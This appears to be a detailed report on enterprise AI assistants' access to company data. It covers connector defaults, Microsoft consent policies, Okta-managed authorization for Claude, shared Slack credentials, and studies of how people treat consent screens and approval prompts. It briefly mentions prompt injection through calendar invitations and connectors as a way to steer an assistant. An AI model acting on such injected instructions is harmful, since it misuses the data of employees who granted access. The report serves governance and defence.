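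When a company's calendars are with Google, Copilot is an outside assistant, and the company can limit it in two places. It can turn off the Gmail connector in Microsoft's admin center and leave Gmail scopes off Google's list of allowed scopes. The second step is worthwhile because Microsoft keeps adding connectors. In April, Microsoft listed Google connectors only for Calendar and Contacts, so an administrator who approved those had no Gmail connector to turn off.

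Gemini can't meet the requirement unless the company takes Gmail away from the employees concerned. So a company that stores everything with Google can impose this limit on ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, but not on Gemini while those employees keep Gmail.

Even where the limit works, a prompt injection can reach the assistant through a calendar invitation, and many companies accept invitations from anyone outside. An assistant with read-only calendar access and no other connectors would have few ways to act on the injection.

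## What is allowed before anyone changes a setting?

The defaults depend on the product and, for ChatGPT and Claude, on the plan. Copilot's federated connectors and the apps in ChatGPT Business are on from the start. ChatGPT Enterprise starts with a small selection of apps, and on Claude's company plans no connector works until an Owner adds it. The table gives the defaults as of early December 2026, unless it gives another date. A dash marks a default that the company's help page doesn't give.

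| Product and plan | Connectors | Tools that change data | Does the assistant ask first? | Later additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business | On | On for Google Drive | – | New apps are on |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | A selected set is on in new workspaces | Off for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides | Before consequential actions (June 2026) | New apps are generally off |
| Claude, individual plans | Available once the user connects an account | Available | Depends on the user's setting for each tool | – |
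| Claude Team | Off until an Owner adds them | Available unless an Owner restricts them; file transfers are off | Yes, in Cowork | An Owner has to add each new connector; members can request one |
| Claude Enterprise | Off until an Owner adds them | Available unless an Owner restricts them; file transfers are off | Yes, in Cowork | An Owner has to add each new connector; requests are off |
| Copilot's federated connectors | On for people with a Copilot license | On with the connector | Yes, except before reading | New connectors turn on after a week's review (April 2026); new write tools ask first |
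| Google Workspace, for outside assistants with no access level | Employees can connect any of them | Whatever the employee grants in unrestricted services | Depends on the assistant | The same rule covers new assistants |

OpenAI applies the selected set of apps only to new Enterprise and Edu workspaces, so an older workspace keeps the apps it had. Two companies on the same plan can therefore have different apps enabled, even if neither has changed its settings this year.

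ChatGPT Enterprise's defaults are stricter about which apps are on than about when ChatGPT must ask for approval. When OpenAI introduced the workspace's approval setting on 8 June, the default was "Important actions", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* (2026). This let ChatGPT read from apps without asking and required approval only for actions that could have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. OpenAI has since renamed the options, and the closest match is now "Allow low-risk actions". Copilot, by contrast, asks before every change until the employee tells it to stop.

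OpenAI also made an exception for dots, its always-on agents. Releasebot's *ChatGPT Enterprise/EDU Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that administrators could preview them from 4 November and opt out before they became available by default on 18 November. A company that missed the notice would have had the agents available, though not necessarily connected to any apps.

The two company plans for Claude differ mainly in whether members can request connectors. On a Team plan, a member can press "Request" on a connector's page in the directory. An Owner can then approve the request, decline it, or decline it and block further requests. Anthropic says approval adds the connector for the whole organization, though each member still has to sign in. File transfers, which let Claude upload files to a connected service or download them from it, are off by default on both plans.

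On Enterprise plans, an administrator can also choose whether custom roles get new features by default. Anthropic says roles set to "All capabilities" or "All generally available" gain new capabilities as they launch, while roles set to "Only selected" don't. "All capabilities" includes beta features and computer use, in which Claude operates the apps on a person's screen.

### When an existing connector gains new tools

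The access a default gives can grow even if the setting stays the same. A company that left Copilot's connectors on in April was allowing tools that could only read. In October, Microsoft began adding tools that could write and delete, and these were on wherever the connector was on because they come with it. Microsoft had told administrators in a notice of 21 September, quoted by KBY Technologies, that "no action is required to receive the feature".

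In April, Microsoft said that each new connector it publishes would be visible only to administrators for the first seven days, and that they could disable it during that time. Because that period starts when the connector first appears, it would not have helped an administrator who had approved a read-only connector in spring and wanted to reconsider when the same connector gained the ability to delete pages.

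OpenAI handled a similar change more cautiously on ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans. When it moved its actions for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides into the Google Drive app, it left them off on those plans until an administrator enabled them, though they were on for Business plans. In June, OpenAI also let Enterprise and Edu workspaces enable new Slack actions, such as joining a channel or uploading a file.

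A small business probably gets the looser default because it may have nobody whose job is to turn features on. But it may also have nobody checking which features are on, which is a reason to worry about that default.

### How Microsoft tightened its default for outside apps

The connected service's defaults matter as much as the assistant's. For example, an employee may want to connect a new assistant to their work mail when their company has never chosen settings for outside apps.

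If the mail is with Google, the employee can probably connect an assistant to it. Google lets users sign in to any third-party app by default, and the app can request any data that isn't in a restricted service. The employee needs help only if an administrator has restricted Gmail.

If the mail is with Microsoft, the employee now needs an administrator's approval. Besides the three standard choices for user consent, Entra has a policy that Microsoft manages itself, and this is the default. Microsoft has tightened it three times since the summer of 2025:

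| Rollout | Data | Permissions that employees can no longer grant alone |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | Files and sites | `Files.Read.All`, `Files.ReadWrite.All`, `Sites.Read.All`, `Sites.ReadWrite.All` |
| October–November 2025 | Exchange and Teams | Twenty permissions in Microsoft Graph: six for mail, five for mailbox folders, items and settings, five for calendars, two for chats and two for online meetings; also four for older ways of reaching a mailbox, such as IMAP |
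| June–July 2026 | More Exchange data | Eight more in Microsoft Graph: four for tasks (reading or changing the user's own, and reading or changing shared ones), three for contacts (changing the user's own, and reading or changing shared ones) and `People.Read`, which lists the people most relevant to the user |

Microsoft (2025) said it made the first change because employees who let outside apps read files and sites can overexpose the company's content. The second change covered even limited permissions such as `Calendars.ReadBasic`, which leaves out the body and attachments of each event but now requires an administrator's approval. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* shows that the change stopped new users from adding Doodle, a scheduling service that asks for full access to calendars.

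Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* gives the full list, which had 36 entries by May 2026. `Mail.Send`, the Graph permission for sending mail as the user, isn't among them. If nothing else in the policy covers it, an employee may still be able to let an unapproved assistant send their mail, though not read it, which would leave a gap for companies worried about prompt injection.

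Employees can still grant these permissions to approved, popular mail apps if their company uses a second policy that Microsoft manages (Microsoft, 2026). In Entra, this is the option to enable user consent for popular mail clients.

### Why old consents and custom policies stayed as they were

A consent policy governs only new grants, so none of the three changes disconnected anyone. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) presents this as a way to avoid interruptions. People who had already consented to an app could keep using it, but new users and apps requesting broader permissions needed approval.

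Because of this, companies' scheduling apps did not all stop working at once, but the grants employees had made under the loosest rules also remained in effect.

Custom policies stayed the same because Microsoft changed only the policy it manages. Companies that had written their own rules or had already turned off user consent weren't using that policy. Leaving custom policies alone makes sense for a company that chose stricter rules, but a company that wrote a permissive policy years ago, perhaps to get one app working, gained no protection from the changes.

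### Copilot's own connectors were on

While Microsoft was making it harder for outside assistants to reach its customers' data, it was giving Copilot more access to data held elsewhere. According to cloudscout.one's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft began rolling out federated connectors to users on 9 February 2026. They became generally available in April and were on by default, as were any connectors Microsoft added later.

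The first consent change prevented employees from granting the permissions that ChatGPT needed to fetch files from SharePoint and OneDrive. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Block Users Granting Third-Party App Access to User Sites* said in June 2025 that a cynic might conclude Microsoft wanted to reserve those files for Copilot. The more charitable reading is that Microsoft wanted to stop employees from exposing files by accident.

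The kinder reading seems more likely as an account of the motive, since the changes also hit services such as Doodle that hardly compete with Copilot. The effect still favors Copilot. An employee needs an administrator before ChatGPT can read their Outlook calendar, but can connect Copilot to a Google calendar without one if both companies' defaults are in place. (Google also favors its own products to some extent, because it trusts most Google-owned apps by default.)

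However, the two Microsoft defaults cover different data. The consent policy protects data that Microsoft stores for the customer, while a Copilot connector reaches data in another company's service, where that company's rules still apply and the employee still has to sign in. Copilot's default of "on" is therefore less open than it sounds, although it lets each employee decide whether to connect.

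### The deadline for replacing Copilot's off switch

In May 2026, a month after the connectors became generally available, companies that didn't want them on got a single command to turn them all off. Topedia's *How to disable all Federated Copilot Connectors by default* (2026) found that the command took up to ten minutes to disable existing connectors in the admin center and a few hours to take effect for users. The command also kept future connectors off.

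Microsoft retired the command on 25 August in favor of the "Allowed agent types" setting, but sources differ on the deadline for administrators to check the new setting. The notice that itelio reproduces gives 5 October, when the setting would begin to govern connectors in every organization. Collab365 Spaces gives 20 October, citing guidance that Microsoft updated on 27 August.

The two dates probably refer to different events. The new setting took effect on 5 October, and companies that had used the old command apparently had until 20 October to recreate their block before it lapsed. Only Collab365 Spaces gives the later date, so 5 October was the safer date to plan for.

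Administrators could easily have missed both. In August, Microsoft also moved connector management to a new page and said in its notice, which appears in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, that existing policies would continue to apply and no action was required. An administrator who read only that notice would have had no reason to look for another about the off switch.

It is less clear what happened to companies that did nothing. Asböck writes that the retirement didn't change which connectors were on, and that the existing "Allowed agent types" configuration would govern them from October. Both can be true only if that configuration already matched the old block. If it allowed every type of publisher, the block could have lapsed, the risk Collab365 Spaces describes.

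Administrators also can't work out the result from the documentation. Heil found that Microsoft doesn't specify whether the three publisher checkboxes are ticked by default, so administrators have to open the page and look. Checking is still worthwhile, because the write tools arrived in the same month. A company that blocked read-only connectors in June could have had connectors that delete records by November.

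### The fault that turned off write actions in ChatGPT

OpenAI reported that a fault in late April 2026 had automatically disabled write actions for some connectors in some ChatGPT workspaces. Administrators could turn the actions back on manually while OpenAI worked on a fix. OpenAI later reported that all the affected services had recovered.

The fault was in the safer direction, and employees were more likely to notice it than the opposite fault. Repairing it still carried some risk, because an administrator who had allowed the assistant to edit documents but not share them could have allowed both by turning on every write action. A dated list of the intended settings would help administrators avoid this mistake and check whether their company's Copilot block was still in place after October.

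### Should connectors start on or off?

Microsoft's case for turning connectors on by default is convenience. Microsoft (2026) says that a company's knowledge is spread across project boards, customer records and wikis, and that connectors bring it into Copilot with the permissions people already have. The same catalog now appears in Copilot Chat, Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Researcher, so administrators don't have to manage a separate one for each product. Requiring approval for each of the hundreds of available connectors would leave many employees waiting for tools that pose little risk, such as a search of published medical research.

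Microsoft also describes the catalog as a place to find "approved connectors", but under its defaults these can include connectors that no one at the company has reviewed.

Administrators who object are often worried about contracts as well as security. Topedia prefers to turn such features off first and then enable them for a pilot group, especially when they access external data. Microsoft's data protection addendum doesn't cover data from federated connectors, so Topedia advises companies to review each provider's terms on licensing and data location. A week is a short time for that review, particularly if several connectors arrive at once.

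*Control 2.16*, part of a governance guide for financial firms, goes further and recommends disabling all federated connectors as a baseline. One risk it lists is that information from one business unit's tools could appear in another unit's Copilot answers. Banks have rules to keep some departments apart, and those rules may not extend to data that Copilot fetches live from elsewhere.

How much the default settings matter depends on how many companies keep them, and vendors don't appear to publish figures on this. KBY Technologies says people usually choose "Always allow" within a week of seeing a permission prompt, but it presents this as its own interpretation and gives no data. The claim is also about users, who may change a setting that interrupts them sooner than administrators change one they never see.

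Microsoft evidently expected many companies to have kept its default consent policy. Its three consent changes affected only those companies, so the changes would have achieved little if most had written their own policies. This evidence is indirect, but if companies have also kept the defaults for Copilot's connectors, most companies' exposure depends on what Microsoft chose for them.

Microsoft could leave connectors on by default for reading data, which preserves most of the convenience, but repeat the seven-day review whenever a connector gains its first tool for changing or deleting data. Companies that wanted the new tools would wait a week, but others would have a chance to refuse them before an employee could click "Always allow".

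## Who gives consent when employees never see a consent screen?

An administrator usually consents on employees' behalf. Administrators can accept an app's permissions for the whole organization, or let the company's identity provider approve connections as employees sign in. An assistant can also use a shared credential, which an administrator or a colleague sets up once for many people to use.

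Employees have more say in some of these arrangements than in others. After an administrator consents in Microsoft Entra, each employee still chooses whether to connect an account to ChatGPT. If an identity provider approves the connections, an employee may open Claude for the first time and find several services already connected. With a shared credential, the people with the most at stake may be those whose documents the shared account can open, some of whom may never have used the assistant.

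### How administrators grant ChatGPT its Microsoft permissions

Some of ChatGPT's actions in Outlook, Teams and SharePoint need permissions that an Entra administrator has to grant for the whole organization. In ChatGPT, a workspace administrator sees which actions depend on each permission and selects the permissions to request. A company that doesn't want ChatGPT to send mail can leave out the permission for sending mail and keep that action off.

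ChatGPT then opens Entra, where someone who can consent for the organization reviews the request. According to OpenAI, this page has no checkboxes, so the reviewer can only accept all the requested permissions or cancel. The reviewer and the ChatGPT administrator may be different people. If so, a reviewer who objects to one permission has to cancel and ask the ChatGPT administrator for a shorter list.

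One request can cover several Microsoft apps, so a reviewer expecting a request for calendar access should check whether it also includes mail. The request can also include permissions for actions marked "Upcoming", which ChatGPT doesn't offer yet. Approving these early avoids a second review, but it means granting access for features that nobody at the company has been able to test.

Accepting the request doesn't turn on any actions or connect anyone's account. An administrator still has to enable the actions in ChatGPT, and employees may have to connect or reconnect their accounts. ChatGPT's "Approved" label means only that the permission was in the last request completed through ChatGPT. The label could be out of date if someone later revokes the grant in Entra, so the current status needs to be checked there.

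A Google administrator can similarly install an app from Google Workspace Marketplace for the whole domain and accept its scopes on employees' behalf. With domain-wide delegation, employees don't even have to sign in. OpenAI supports this delegation for some administrator-managed Google Drive setups.

Anthropic's *Give Claude access to your tools* advises companies to limit delegation to a single account and the fewest possible scopes. Without the single-account limit, a program that needs only one shared calendar could act as the chief executive.

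### How an identity provider approves a connection

Enterprise-managed authorization is an extension to the Model Context Protocol that replaces the employee's click on a consent screen with a signed statement from the company's identity provider. The Model Context Protocol project declared it stable in June 2026, arguing that the usual approach makes every employee authorize every service separately and leaves security teams without a consistent policy. The usual approach also lets people link a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

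Claude was the first assistant to implement the extension, and Anthropic now calls the feature auto-connect. The signed statement is an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG, a format that Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, define in a draft standard. Suppose an employee signs in to Claude through Okta and needs Asana, a program for managing projects:

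1. The employee signs in, and Claude receives proof of the sign-in from Okta.
2. Claude sends that proof back to Okta and asks for an ID-JAG addressed to Asana, listing the scopes it wants.
3. Okta checks the company's policy, such as which groups may use Asana through Claude. If the policy allows it, Okta signs an ID-JAG that identifies the employee, Claude and Asana, and can list the scopes granted.
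4. Claude presents the ID-JAG to Asana's authorization server. The server checks the signature and confirms that the ID-JAG comes from an issuer it trusts for this company, is meant for Asana and belongs to Claude.
5. Asana issues an access token, which Claude attaches to its tool calls as it would after an ordinary OAuth grant.

Okta doesn't issue the access token, and Asana can still refuse the request or apply its own rules. Asana can't use the ID-JAG to get into Slack, because an ID-JAG is valid only at the service it is addressed to. The ID-JAG in the draft's example expires after five minutes.

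People often use a consent screen to choose an account and a workspace as well as to give permission, according to WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant* (2026), a post from a company that sells sign-in software. Without that screen, the service has to work out the account and workspace from the ID-JAG. If it matches the employee to the wrong record, it can create a second account for someone who already has one.

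Companies can also use a beta version of auto-connect that works without an identity provider. Anthropic signs the assertion, which confirms that the person is a current member of the company's Claude organization and gives their email address. It contains nothing about the person's groups, so the service can't use it to treat a contractor differently from a manager.

This is easier to set up, but it removes an independent check. Okta is a separate company that applies the employer's policy before Claude gets access, whereas with an assertion from Claude, the assistant's maker vouches for its own users. The service also has to check the full issuer address to tell which customer a user belongs to. Customers' addresses differ only in the ID at the end, so a service that checked only the domain name could admit another company's staff.

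The administrator may still see one consent screen. Some services let an administrator click "Connect" in Claude's setup and approve a page that names the company's workspace. By approving it, the administrator tells the service to trust the chosen issuer for everyone in that workspace, which is a much larger decision than an employee makes on an ordinary consent screen.

### Who can narrow the scopes?

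Three parties can remove scopes before Claude gets a token. The company chooses in Claude which scopes the assistant may request through the identity provider, and can narrow the list for particular roles. The identity provider can then grant fewer scopes than Claude requested, and the service can grant fewer than the ID-JAG contains.

Imagine a project tool with separate scopes for reading, editing and deleting tasks:

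| Step | Who decides | Employee's scopes | Contractor's scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's request | The company, in Claude's settings | Read, edit | Read, edit |
| ID-JAG | The company, in its identity provider | Read, edit | Read |
| Access token | The service, under its own policy | Read, edit | Read |

The employee isn't asked for consent at any point in this sequence. Someone who would have unticked "edit" on a consent screen gets a token that allows editing. They can still set Claude's editing tools to "Never", but the token will continue to allow editing.

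Scopes are optional in an ID-JAG, so an identity provider may send one without any. The service's own policy would then presumably determine what the token allows. An administrator who relies on Okta to keep contractors from editing should therefore test the connection with a contractor's account.

Parecki and colleagues also allow an ID-JAG to carry rich authorization requests. If the service supported them, a company could let an assistant read only one chat channel.

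### How access ends when an employee leaves

If an employee has connected ten services through ordinary OAuth grants, the company may have ten grants to revoke. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes revocation through the identity provider as a single step that takes effect immediately. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, an access token that the service has already issued keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it.

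Removing the employee stops Claude from getting new tokens. Under this arrangement, Claude doesn't use a refresh token from the service, so each renewal requires a new assertion, which the identity provider won't issue for a removed employee. However, if the service's tokens last an hour and Claude renewed one at 10:00, an employee removed at 10:05 could still have access until 11:00. The token in the draft's example lasts 24 hours.

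The service sets how long its tokens last. Short lifetimes cause employees little inconvenience because Claude can renew a token without involving them, and Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* presents this as an advantage. A company could reasonably ask each vendor for its token lifetime before relying on Okta to end access quickly. The time left on a token after an employee's access is removed probably matters most for tasks that are already running, because someone who can no longer sign in to Claude can't easily start new ones.

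None of this ends grants that the employee made personally, such as a connection to a service outside the managed list.

### What Claude does if the managed route fails

An Owner can keep ordinary browser sign-in enabled alongside managed authorization. Claude then tries managed authorization first and, if it fails, asks the member to sign in individually. Anthropic says this keeps people from losing access while their company fixes a problem with its identity provider.

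Falling back to an ordinary sign-in is useful during an outage but could undermine a deliberate refusal, and Anthropic's instructions don't distinguish between the two. If Okta declines to issue an ID-JAG because a contractor isn't allowed to use Notion through Claude, Claude may offer the contractor an ordinary sign-in instead, and Notion might accept it.

A company that wants the identity provider's decision to be final for a connector should require managed authorization for it. Each custom role in Claude also has a setting for how members connect, which can apply to all connectors or to individual ones. This lets a company try managed authorization with one team before changing anything for the others.

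### Where managed authorization works

Support is still limited, and the list for Claude doesn't include the services in the contract example.

| | Supported | Announced, untested or partial |
|---|---|---|
| Identity providers | Okta | C1 issues ID-JAGs; Microsoft Entra ID is untested with Atlassian |
| Assistants and other clients | Claude, including Claude Code and Cowork | Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, in preview since June |
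| Services, through Claude | Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Datadog, Figma, Granola, Linear, Notion, Slack and Supabase | Exa, Miro and Zoom, announced in August as coming soon |

The list of services doesn't include Gmail, Google Drive or Microsoft 365. An employee who wants Claude to find a contract in Drive and email it therefore still needs an OAuth grant from Google, even if the company manages its other connectors through Okta.

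The shortage of supported identity providers may matter even more. C1 documents how services can accept the ID-JAGs it issues, but Claude's setup for managed assertions still requires Okta. Atlassian's *Add Microsoft Entra ID Supportability for Enterprise Managed Authentication (XAA)* records requests from customers who sign in through Entra, which Atlassian hasn't yet tested or documented for this purpose. For these customers, Claude's own assertions may be the only way to auto-connect, and only to services that accept them.

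Model Context Protocol's June list of adopters didn't include OpenAI or Google. A company that uses both Claude and ChatGPT might therefore approve an employee's Asana connection centrally in Claude but rely on the employee's own grant in ChatGPT.

### Claude Tag gives a Slack channel its own access

Managed authorization still connects each employee's own account. Claude Tag, a beta product that lets people give Claude work in Slack, can instead use an account that belongs to Claude. An administrator connects that account to a service and chooses the channels where Claude Tag can use it. Members can also let Claude Tag use the connectors on their own Claude accounts.

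| | Channel connector | Personal connector |
|---|---|---|
| Account | One that an administrator set up for Claude | The member's own |
| Who can use it | Anyone in the channel | Only that member, for their own requests |
| Permission to use it | The administrator decides | Claude asks the member, who can save the answer |
| Work that Claude starts by itself | Can use it | Can't use it |
| Whose name the work appears under | Claude's | The member's |

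The channel connector's access depends mostly on the account it uses. Claude Tag has no setting that limits a connector to certain folders or projects, so Anthropic tells companies to limit the account instead. For Google Drive, a company can create a user such as `claude@yourcompany.example.com` and share only the folders Claude needs with that user.

Whoever shares a folder with that address in effect consents for everyone in the channel. They may not realize it, because sharing with Claude looks much like sharing with a colleague. An administrator who connects a personal login creates a worse problem, because everyone in the channel can then use Claude to reach whatever that administrator can open.

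When an administrator adds the first credential for a service from the Connectors tab, the credential works in every channel by default as soon as they save it. To make a finance system available only in the finance channel, the administrator can add the credential from that channel's page instead. They can also put it in a new bundle, a set of connectors and other access that applies nowhere until someone assigns it.

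For many credentials, an administrator can also restrict the type of request, for example by allowing Claude to fetch records but not delete them. This restriction doesn't limit which records Claude can fetch. If the account behind the credential can read every customer's file, so can everyone who uses the connector.

A company can avoid storing a long-lived key by running its own authorization server. Claude then presents a short-lived token that, according to Anthropic, identifies the organization and the agent in one Slack channel. The company's server decides whether to grant access, and it can treat the finance channel differently from the sales channel. But because the token represents the channel's agent, the server can't use it to apply the permissions of the person who asked.

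### Workspace Agents and their builders

A similar question arises with ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, but the person who sets up the access may be an ordinary employee. Someone builds an agent for a repeated task, such as preparing a weekly sales report, and publishes it for colleagues.

Which account the agent uses depends on where people run it. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that an agent in ChatGPT can use each person's own connection where the app supports this. In Slack, it generally uses shared connections or ones the builder configured, because Slack can't pause the work while each person signs in. The same agent may therefore give an employee different answers in ChatGPT and Slack.

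The April overview lists a separate permission for publishing agents with shared connections. Companies would do well to give it to fewer people than the permission to build agents. A builder who connects a personal mailbox to test an agent and later publishes the agent with that connection could expose the mailbox to colleagues, probably without meaning to.

Builders can also change the default that a person must approve actions that write data. The approval levels that an administrator chooses for apps, such as "Always ask", apply to ChatGPT conversations but not to Workspace Agents. A company could therefore require approval for every email sent from a conversation while one of its agents sends email without approval.

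Administrators still have firmer controls. Builders can't use actions that an administrator has turned off, and limits on an action's parameters, such as approved email domains, apply across the workspace. Eligible companies can also use OpenAI's compliance tools to inspect each agent's configuration, changes to it and a record of each run. This information is enough to find an agent with an unsafe connection if someone reviews it.

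### When a member asks for a document they can't open

Suppose a sales employee asks the assistant to summarize next year's salary plan, which is stored in a company drive. The employee's account can't open the file, but the shared account, if there is one, can.

| How the assistant reaches the file | Does the employee get a summary? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with the employee's account, after an administrator consented to delegated permissions | No |
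| Claude, with managed authorization for the employee's account | No |
| Claude Tag, with the employee's personal connector | No |
| Claude Tag, with the channel's connector | Yes |
| Workspace Agent in ChatGPT, with the employee's own connection | No |
| Workspace Agent in Slack, with a shared connection | Yes |

Anthropic confirms that, in Claude Tag, Claude can read and summarize such a document in the channel for anyone who asks, even someone the drive's owner has refused access. The employee doesn't need to trick the assistant or get around a setting, because the request comes from Claude's account and the drive checks that account's permissions.

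In a Slack channel with connectors, membership is a kind of file permission. A manager who invites a contractor to the channel may also give them access to everything the connectors can read, even if the manager has never seen a list of what that includes.

Personal connectors prevent this, but they can still expose a file. If the head of finance asks about the salary plan in the same channel, Claude can open it with the head's permissions, and everyone there can read the answer. Claude checks results for sensitive content such as pay and holds back what it flags until the person who asked approves. This check doesn't cover whether the other people in the channel have the same access.

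Members can choose "Allow with review" to see every result before Claude posts it. On Enterprise plans, an administrator can require this review for everyone. No setting turns off personal connectors in channels altogether, so a company that wants to keep a service out of channels has to restrict the connector itself.

### One mistake for two thousand people

The main argument for central approval is that someone can see and undo it. Cameron Leavenworth, an engineer at the finance company Ramp, says in Anthropic's launch post that 2,000 employees received their connectors through Okta with no extra steps. If each employee had consented individually to ten services, Ramp might have had up to 20,000 grants to track.

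The drawback of administrator consent is that one mistake affects everyone. If 2,000 employees decide independently, and each has a 1% chance of accepting a request they should refuse, about 20 will accept it and at least one almost certainly will. If an equally careless administrator decides for all of them, there is a 1% chance that all 2,000 accounts are exposed and a 99% chance that none are. On average, 20 accounts are exposed either way.

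Central approval is much safer if an attacker needs only one account, for example to read a price list that every employee can open. It doesn't have this advantage if the harm grows with each account, as with private mailboxes, and a company may find one large leak harder to survive than a series of small ones. Administrators are probably more careful than the average employee, which favors central approval, but they are also more attractive targets for anyone who wants a bad app approved.

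Central approval can also give a connector to people who would never have requested it. Supabase (2026), which runs databases for software developers, says that previously only an organization's owners could authorize its connection to Claude. Now an administrator authorizes it once, and every employee who signs in to Claude can use it within the projects and permissions they already have. This is better than sharing personal access tokens, which Supabase's security chief says was the alternative. But an employee who never queries a database now has a connector that an attacker could exploit through prompt injection.

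Companies can reduce this problem by giving each connector only to the roles that need it and starting with a read scope. I would use managed authorization for services where employees' permissions differ, and shared credentials only for material that everyone in the channel could already open, such as a product manual or the team's task list.

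## Do people understand consent screens and approval prompts?

People usually understand what a consent screen allows when researchers ask them. In everyday use, many forget that they granted access, and few go back to check. They do worse with approval prompts, which interrupt other work and are often hard to judge. In the largest recent test, people approved most of the dangerous requests and grew less careful as they saw more prompts. They were reviewing commands in a coding program, so someone checking an email may behave differently.

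### What people remember granting

The most detailed study of Google grants, *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021), is older than today's assistants. In spring 2021, the researchers asked 432 Google users whether they had ever let an outside app into their account, and about half (52%) remembered doing so. Later, 214 of them installed a browser extension that read the list of connected apps in their Google account. Of these 214 people, 95 had answered "no" or "unsure" to the earlier question, and 52 of those 95 had at least one app connected.

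The extension found connected apps on 143 participants' accounts, and the researchers asked each of these participants about up to three of the apps. A third of them couldn't recall authorizing at least one app, and about half hadn't known that at least one could access data in their account. Some had deleted an app from their phone and assumed that this ended its access.

Participants were more concerned about an app seeing their "personal info" than about one that could read, send and permanently delete all their Gmail, even though the Gmail permission is broader. Several trusted an app because Google let it connect. One wrote, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google", but an app doesn't need a partnership with Google to ask for access.

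About 80% of participants with connected apps said they rarely or never reviewed them. After seeing the list, 43% wanted to remove at least one app, usually one they no longer used, but Balash and colleagues didn't check whether anybody removed any apps. More than half of the participants also said they would like apps to ask for approval every time they accessed the account, though later studies of agents suggest they would soon have regretted it.

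In a newer survey, *OAuthHub* (2026) asked 100 people about three requests for access: Zoom to their calendar, Uber to their email, and the note-taking app Notability to their Google Drive. Between 91% and 97% recognized that the usual OAuth permissions would give the app full access to that data. More than 40% leaned toward refusing. When the request covered only the data the app needed, that share fell from 42.5% to 12% for Zoom, and by more than half for the other two.

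These results are consistent with each other if the main problem is that people don't pay attention. The Google users had accepted real consent screens while trying to get something else done, whereas people in the newer survey only had to think about the permissions. The researchers warn that people may pay less attention in real life, or may want the service enough to accept the risk.

The way permissions are presented can help people make more private choices. In *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information on Web Single Sign-On Login Decisions*, Morkonda, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2023) showed 200 people how much data each way of signing in to a website would share, and many switched to a more private option. But an assistant's consent screen normally presents a single request, with nothing to compare it to.

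### Which data would people let an agent use?

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants read short scenarios and decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool. Their answers for four tools that resemble common connectors were:

| Tool | Always share | Share, but ask next time | Refuse, but ask next time | Never share |
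|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work calendar | 43.8% | 47.4% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Work email | 27.7% | 53.6% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Work file storage | 22.6% | 64.5% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
| Banking | 24.8% | 50.6% | 11.3% | 13.2% |

For all four, the most common answer was to share this time and decide again later. People seem willing to let an agent use their work data but reluctant to give it permanent permission.

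But participants often decided badly. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need, and the researchers had warned participants about this possibility. Nobody chose correctly for every item. Participants shared unneeded data 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, compared with 38% when they recognized it as unnecessary. Users would therefore be likely to share a salary file if an assistant mistakenly presented it as essential to a task.

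People are more consistent about some subjects than others. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything when the data concerned entertainment or smart homes. Roughly half did so for work, health and social life, and between 32% and 44% did so for shopping, finance and travel.

Wu and colleagues then built a program to predict each person's choices from their earlier answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. Its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but they covered only about a quarter of the requests.

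That result is less impressive than it sounds, because people allowed 69% of the requests in the test and a program that always guessed "yes" would have matched them that often. The test also left out every "ask next time" answer, which removed the cases where people were least sure. The tested program would have allowed 15% of the requests that people wanted to refuse, which is a high rate for access to a mailbox.

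Programmers who use agents set some firmer limits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. But 58.9% would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, while only 23.4% ruled out letting it delete files. This may partly be because an agent rarely needs a mailbox to write code. Even so, many people who know agents well refuse the kind of access that an office assistant usually requests first.

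### Do frequent prompts make people approve without reading?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post gave the figure as 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because a careful reader would also approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless. How often people approve the harmful requests matters more.

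Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline supports the claim about frequent prompts, but repetition can't be the whole explanation, because more than four in five testers who saw the command early also approved it. The testers worked in a test environment, where they would have lost nothing if the database had been destroyed. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these prompts. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

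People's accounts of their own behavior are consistent with this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) questioned 16 users of AI agents before an experiment. Three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

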